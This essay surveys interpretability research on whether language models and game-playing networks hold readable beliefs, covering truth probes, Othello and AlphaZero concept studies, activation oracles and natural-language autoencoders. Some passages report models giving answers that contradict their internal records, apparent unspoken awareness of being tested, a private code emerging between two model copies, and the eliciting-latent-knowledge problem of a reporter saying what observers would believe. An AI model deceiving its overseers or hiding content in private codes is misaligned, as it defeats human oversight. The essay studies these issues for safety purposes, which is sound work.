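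The probes were more useful when the model's answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the simple sentences, and the score for the model's answers fell to 0.49, while the probes still scored 0.99. When they trained the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish, its answers scored 0, but the probes scored 0.68. In both cases the model seems to have represented the text mostly correctly and then given an answer that contradicted that representation.

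The experiment shows that we can't always infer the model's record from its answers, but it doesn't establish that the model believed one thing and asserted another. A person who follows the instruction to answer the opposite isn't lying and doesn't have contradictory beliefs. The Spanish case is closer to deception, but the training may only have added a habit of giving wrong answers without changing the record.

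The record that the probes read can also be wrong. For example, when the text described a woman as a chief executive, the model tended to say that the executive was a man. The probes made this kind of mistake too, though less often, so the stereotype seems to affect how the model matches people to jobs as well as how it answers.

The probes' lists are orderly partly because of how the probes work. They match each mention of a country to exactly one name, so they can't assign a single mention of Italy to both Greg and Laura. They can still place Greg in two countries, however, and they have no way to indicate that Greg does *not* live in Italy. Feng and colleagues also found that the tags didn't clearly separate the second and third people in a text about three. And *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when a text describes objects going in and out of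 boxes, Llama 3.1 70B's activation at the final word doesn't consistently contain a record of what is in every box. Storing fixed facts about two people may be much easier than keeping a whole situation up to date.

### Whose logic is it?

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a man who forecasts share prices by listening to his uncle. The uncle is always wrong, so the man forecasts well by predicting the opposite. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they are not his uncle's opinions. A probe could similarly turn a network's activations into accurate and coherent readings that don't correspond to anything the network believes.

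Even if the probe adds no coherence of its own, accurate readings will be coherent because truths never contradict one another, however the network organizes its beliefs. If a network recognized each true sentence separately, without connecting "Oslo is in Norway" with "Oslo is not in Norway", a good probe would still read the first as true and the second as false. The results of Dies and colleagues may partly reflect this. Their readings were closest to coherence for cities, which they describe as the most clear-cut of their three subjects. The labels they used to train the probe for "Given *x*, *P*" also follow the logical rules they later tested, so a probe that learned its labels well would nearly pass those tests regardless of what the network believed. One of the simpler probes they tried was further from coherence on the same models, which suggests that some of the incoherence also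 comes from the probe.

They also found that different models tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs, even after allowing for how strongly the models held them. Here too, they note that the models may organize facts in similar ways, but that all of them received the same sentences and the same kind of probe, which could also explain the result.

The most informative cases are those in which the model is wrong. Suppose it mistakenly treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as true and also treats "Oslo is in Norway" as false. This pattern can't come from tracking the facts, because Oslo is in Norway, and it can't easily come from the wording, since neither sentence contains "not". It would be much better evidence than consistency among correct answers that the network itself treats the two claims as incompatible, especially if changing whether it treats one as true also changed how it treats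 the other.

There is some evidence of this kind for single beliefs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied whether models take back wrong answers. Probes classified the answers that models stood by as correct and the ones they took back as incorrect, even when this didn't match the truth. Pushing a model's activations towards "correct" made it less likely to take back its answer. Pushing them towards "incorrect" made it much more likely to do so, and the model also tended to add information, such as a person's place of birth, that it could check the answer against. In this study, a false answer that the model treated as true affected what it did next, as a false belief would.

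Decoding alone can't establish that a model's beliefs obey logic. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences produced by a process whose hidden state they could only infer. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update it after every symbol, and the researchers could read these probabilities from the models' activations. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the probe worked very well. But when the researchers replaced the activations with ones from a different sequence, the model's predictions didn't change as they should have if it had been using those probabilities. The probe's readings obeyed the laws of probability because the ideal observer's probabilities do, and the model apparently made its predictions without using them.

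## Can a network represent something that no sentence of ours expresses?

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what it should look for. If the network divides things up differently, the probe may fail even though the network has the information. Sometimes the researcher can fix this just by choosing different words. It is harder to know what to do if the network relies on a distinction that nobody has a word for, or on a representation that doesn't break up into words.

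### Black and white, or mine and yours

A small and fairly old example is the network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that linear probes, which compute only a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, did poorly at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, so they had to use non-linear probes, which are small neural networks.

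A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023) instead labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe at three of the eight points in the network where they tested it.

| Probe | First point | Fifth point | Seventh point |
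|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty (linear) | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Black, white or empty (non-linear) | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty (linear) | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and who is to move can identify the colour. If 1 stands for "mine" and for "black to move", and 0 for their opposites, the disc is black in the cases (1, 1) and (0, 0) and white in the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1). In any weighted sum, the two black cases have the same total score as the two white cases, so the black cases can't both score higher than the white ones. A linear probe could still recognize empty squares. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that recognized those and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%, roughly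 the same as the first probe.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the new labels matched something the network used. They took 1,000 unfinished games and pushed the activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, to change the owner of its disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li's more complicated method of editing the activations had left 0.12. Pushing towards "empty", to erase a disc, reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

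They also found a direction they hadn't expected, which represents whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions seem to depend on this category too.

The main result has held up. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test on seven families of language model and found further evidence that they represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that researchers have found linear representations of the board even in a network with one layer and one attention head. Because a probe might get most squares right without any information about captures, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimated how accurately one can predict the board without working out which discs have flipped, then measured how much of the gap between that and perfect accuracy each probe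 closed. For "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe was 98.6% accurate and closed 92% of the gap left by the most demanding estimate.

"Mine" is an English word, so the Othello network doesn't represent anything we can't express. But we could easily mistake a failed probe for evidence that the information is missing. A state can also contradict a sentence that uses different categories. If the network represents the disc on e4 as mine when black is to move, this contradicts "The disc on e4 is white", because no position makes both correct.

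### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a more serious test because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. But the match may be worse in deeper layers, where it matters most. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They think the deeper layers use alien representations. That is possible, but the Othello probes for black and white suggest that the concepts might still be there in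 another form.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, without specifying those concepts in advance.

1. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered.
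2. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave each position in the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the corresponding position in the worse one: *v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>, where *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the network's activations for the two positions. Among the lists that did this, they chose one with few weights other than zero. Each such list was a candidate concept.
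3. They tested whether a candidate was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the best moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

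Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the continuations AlphaZero preferred in them, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
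|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did the same on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the new puzzles may have been easier.

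In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then moved it back to e3. The pawn move weakened the black king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to d2 and later advanced a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers describe the concept as something like improving the placement of the pieces to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, but they admit that this may not capture it and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like the old ones.

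This shows that people can learn something from a network's internal states before anyone has found a good description of it. I don't think it shows that the concepts are inexpressible, because the novelty test compares patterns in two collections of games, and a pattern could be missing from human games but easy to describe once someone noticed it.

### Did the players gain a belief or a skill?

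The grandmasters certainly gained some beliefs, such as that bishop to g5 was the best move in a particular position. But beliefs about the old positions don't explain why they did better in new ones.

Schut and colleagues mention that the examples may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely with players who look for such moves anyway. If priming explains the improvement, the grandmasters learned a general proposition that is easy to state, namely that the natural move is often wrong in these puzzles. One could check this by teaching players one concept and testing them on another. The researchers made a similar comparison with the student network, but not with the grandmasters. The network learned less about a concept from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of the concept.

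Another possibility is that the players became better at recognizing a kind of position, as pathologists learn to recognize tumours. Ryle would call this a skill. Stanley and Williamson could say that the players now know of a certain way of handling such positions that it is good, even if they can only refer to it as "that way". This resembles McDowell's reply about the colours on paint cards and has the same weakness. A player can think "that kind of position" only because she can already recognize the kind, so others can't learn from the phrase what the kind is.

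We can't tell from the scores which of these views is right, because the test measured only whether players found the moves. But the answer may not matter much to whether what the players learned can contradict a belief. Suppose a player believes that she should never advance the pawns in front of her king while the queens are on the board. After the training, she sees a position with the queens on the board, and advancing one of those pawns looks to her like the best move. Her judgment contradicts her rule whether or not anyone can state what produced it, just as a speaker's judgment that a sentence sounds wrong can contradict her theory of grammar.

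### Putting activations into words

Researchers can train a language model to describe another model's activations, instead of looking for one concept at a time. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a model learns to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to arbitrary questions. An activation oracle is a language model that takes both activations and text as input. Its makers test it on tasks where they know the answer, such as extracting a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word but never state it.

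An oracle can answer correctly without having read what the activation represents. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was processing and work out the answer from that. Suppose the text was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". An oracle that recovers these words can say that the animal is a spider, even if the model hasn't worked that out yet. An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that further training has left with blind spots for particular concepts.

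Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions. They start with two copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only these paragraphs and tries to recover the original activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure like this:

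score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A pair that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. Their pair scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The text therefore left between a fifth and two fifths of the variation unexplained, though a longer or better description might have captured more.

The text can score well without being true or even making sense. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs they began to produce garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. They later tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor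 relied mostly on the words' meaning.

The researchers also checked whether the explanations matched what the model went on to do. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. In another case, an early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian. According to the explanations, the model represented the writer as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired English questions with answers in other languages.

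### How a fluent sentence can say too much

The explanations also contain many false claims. For example, when the model was reading about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so deletion is not a reliable test of a single claim.

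Some false claims may arise because ordinary sentences tend to be more specific than the states they describe. A witness who remembers only a dark reddish car may say "maroon" when asked for its colour. Similarly, an activation might represent Korean history in a general way, while a natural sentence about it adds the name of a king or a book. If the text doesn't mention that book, the sentence is false, even though the activation may have been accurate.

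A verbalizer may also add content because it is a language model and can draw its own conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could describe something the activation doesn't contain. The summaries they used to start the training were another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, so the verbalizer may have picked up some of that model's assumptions. With oracles that answer questions, the question may also suggest an answer. When the researchers trained their own oracles, simple changes in the wording of a question moved the scores by up to 10%.

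We can check a claim about the text by reading it, but we can't check a claim about what the model believes that way. The explanations sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. To see whether this was right, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, which should have made the belief less likely. In every case, the explanations then mentioned testing less often or equally often. The researchers conclude that the method can detect such a belief but not measure its strength. If 20% of the transcripts count as showing awareness of a test, that doesn't mean the model's credence is 0.2.

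### Information the model doesn't put into words

A model might also use information in a form that it can't report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find the parts of Claude's activations that it is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. A few of these directions accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representations of various concepts, but this small part largely controlled what the model reported. For example, when the model had thought of a sport and the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding part for another sport, the second sport usually became one of the model's likeliest answers. Across all categories, this worked 59%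 of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the representation.

The remaining 93% of a concept may contain information that we could state easily, in a form that doesn't lead the model to say it, so we can't conclude that it is inexpressible. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have used the width. But no number words appeared among the directions the researchers were tracking. When they asked for the width directly, number words did appear, and the model answered "46". Changing the forties to the sixties in these directions changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The information it used to break its lines was therefore unspoken, but the sentence "The line is 46 characters wide" expresses it well enough.

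This is a little like the stored grammar that Stich described, except that Claude could report the width when someone asked.

Another of these experiments came closer to a conflict. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the internal representations it was ready to put into words. Claude then said the passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish. If the state that guided its writing represented the passage as Spanish, that state contradicted its report.

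### Why nobody can say what a pigeon thinks

The philosopher Jacob Beck has asked why, if animals have thoughts, nobody can say exactly what they think. He argues that the best explanation is probably that animals think in a different format. An animal's thought may be hard to state exactly in a sentence for the same kind of reason that a map has no unique paraphrase in sentences. Differences between animals' concepts and ours would not explain why the difficulty is so persistent, because people often coin words for new concepts.

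Beck's main example is the way many animals represent quantities. How well they can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them. A pigeon might distinguish 20 pecks from 40, and 38 from 76, but not 38 from 40. If it thought "20 is fewer than 40" and "38 is fewer than 76" using concepts of the numbers, it should also be able to think "38 is fewer than 40". It can't, so Beck concludes that its representations of quantity violate Evans's generality constraint and are therefore non-conceptual.

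"The pigeon thinks it pecked forty times" is therefore too precise, and "about forty times" is better but still uses our concept of forty. The pigeon's state can nevertheless be wrong. If it represents the number of pecks as around forty, it is incompatible with the pigeon having pecked only five times. So a state can contradict a sentence even if no sentence expresses exactly what the state represents.

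Beck's explanation seems more likely to apply to AlphaZero, which never learned from human descriptions of chess, than to a language model. A language model has learned to predict what people write, so many of its states probably match our words fairly well. Even so, the unspoken line width shows that such a model can also use representations that don't.

### Which of the network's states answers our question?

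Researchers who want to know whether an AI system is safe usually have a question of their own and need to find the states in the network that answer it. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit organization, described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a picture held in front of the camera. The system may have the information that the diamond is gone, but the researchers don't know how to get it out. If they train a second program to answer questions and reward it when its answers look right to people, it may learn to say what someone watching the cameras would believe. (Truth probes face a similar danger when they detect what most people believe.)

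The difficulty is worse if the system's categories don't match ours. Suppose it has a single state for "something that looks exactly like the diamond is on the pedestal", and there are three equally likely possibilities: the diamond is there, a perfect copy is there, or the pedestal is empty. The state is accurate in the first two cases. It contradicts "The pedestal is empty" and raises the probability of "The diamond is there" from 1/3 to 1/2, but it doesn't settle whether the diamond is real. We can express what this state represents, but the system has no state that corresponds to our question, and an accurate translation would have to include that fact.

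A system might instead track the diamond as an enormous arrangement of particles. It would have the answer, but someone would still have to work out which arrangements count as the diamond being there. People have never had to decide this for every strange case, such as a diamond that somebody has taken apart and reassembled.

Collin Burns has argued that methods for finding concepts without human labels should still work on systems more capable than people. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects this idea with the chess study. Such methods don't impose our categories on a network at the start, but somebody still has to interpret what they find. The grandmasters could compare AlphaZero's moves with their own understanding of chess and study its continuations. It is harder to see what would help us interpret the findings if we were asking whether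 a system was deceiving us.

### New notation

Chalmers allows that a system may have attitudes to propositions that neither our language nor its own can express. A log of its thoughts would then need new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly. The Othello board is an easy case, because a grid of 64 squares marked "mine", "yours" or "empty" is a clearer record of what the network represents than 64 sentences would be. For one of AlphaZero's concepts, the notation might be the list of weights and some example positions. A computer could use the weights to pick out further examples, but a person would have to learn the concept from the positions.

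Perception is harder, because the content of an experience may be richer than language. Chalmers suggests two ways to log it. The log could give its reader the experience itself, such as an experience of redness, or it could specify the content less vividly, such as mathematically. The second seems enough to tell whether an experience supports or contradicts a belief. If a log specifies exactly which shades the wall could be for an experience of it to be accurate, a colour-blind reader can calculate whether the experience contradicts "The wall is green", but won't learn from the log how the wall looks.

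To be useful, a notation for a network's states has to let people see what follows from a state and what is incompatible with it. Copying out the whole activation would leave nothing out, but it wouldn't let people see either of these things.

### What a list of beliefs leaves out

Even a perfect translation of a network's beliefs into sentences might miss something that affects how the network behaves. Imagine two networks that both answer "yes" when asked whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome. The first has stored that the tower is in Paris and works out the answer from that. The second has memorized the answer to the question. A log of their standing beliefs could list "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome" for both. But if researchers edited both networks to place the tower in Berlin, the first should start to answer "no", while the second might go on answering "yes". Predicting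 such differences is one of the main reasons for looking inside networks, and the shared log entry would not help with that.

The difficulty comes from the idea that anyone who believes *p* also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. We could count as beliefs only what a network can derive within a fixed amount of computation. But any limit would be arbitrary, and the objector may ask what we gain by talking about beliefs when we could describe the circuits that store facts and those that combine them.

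The Othello network raises the same problem in practice. Nanda and colleagues expected it to work out the board first and then the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, it sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest it has more than one method of finding moves. A list of its correct beliefs about the board and the legal moves would look much the same whichever method it used.

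A more detailed log would help distinguish the two imaginary networks. If it recorded only active judgments, it would presumably include the judgment that the tower is in Paris before the first network's answer but not before the second's. Chalmers also proposes "mechanism logging", which would record the internal process responsible for each attitude. This would distinguish the networks too, although the log would then contain some of the circuit description it was supposed to summarize.

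Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a network's behaviour better than a list of its attitudes. But people could not learn from a complete circuit diagram alone whether the network intends to mislead its users, because "intends" and "mislead" are not terms in the diagram. Someone would still have to say which features of the circuits amount to such an intention. A list of attitudes that included this intention, but not how the network reached it, could still give people a good reason to switch the network off.
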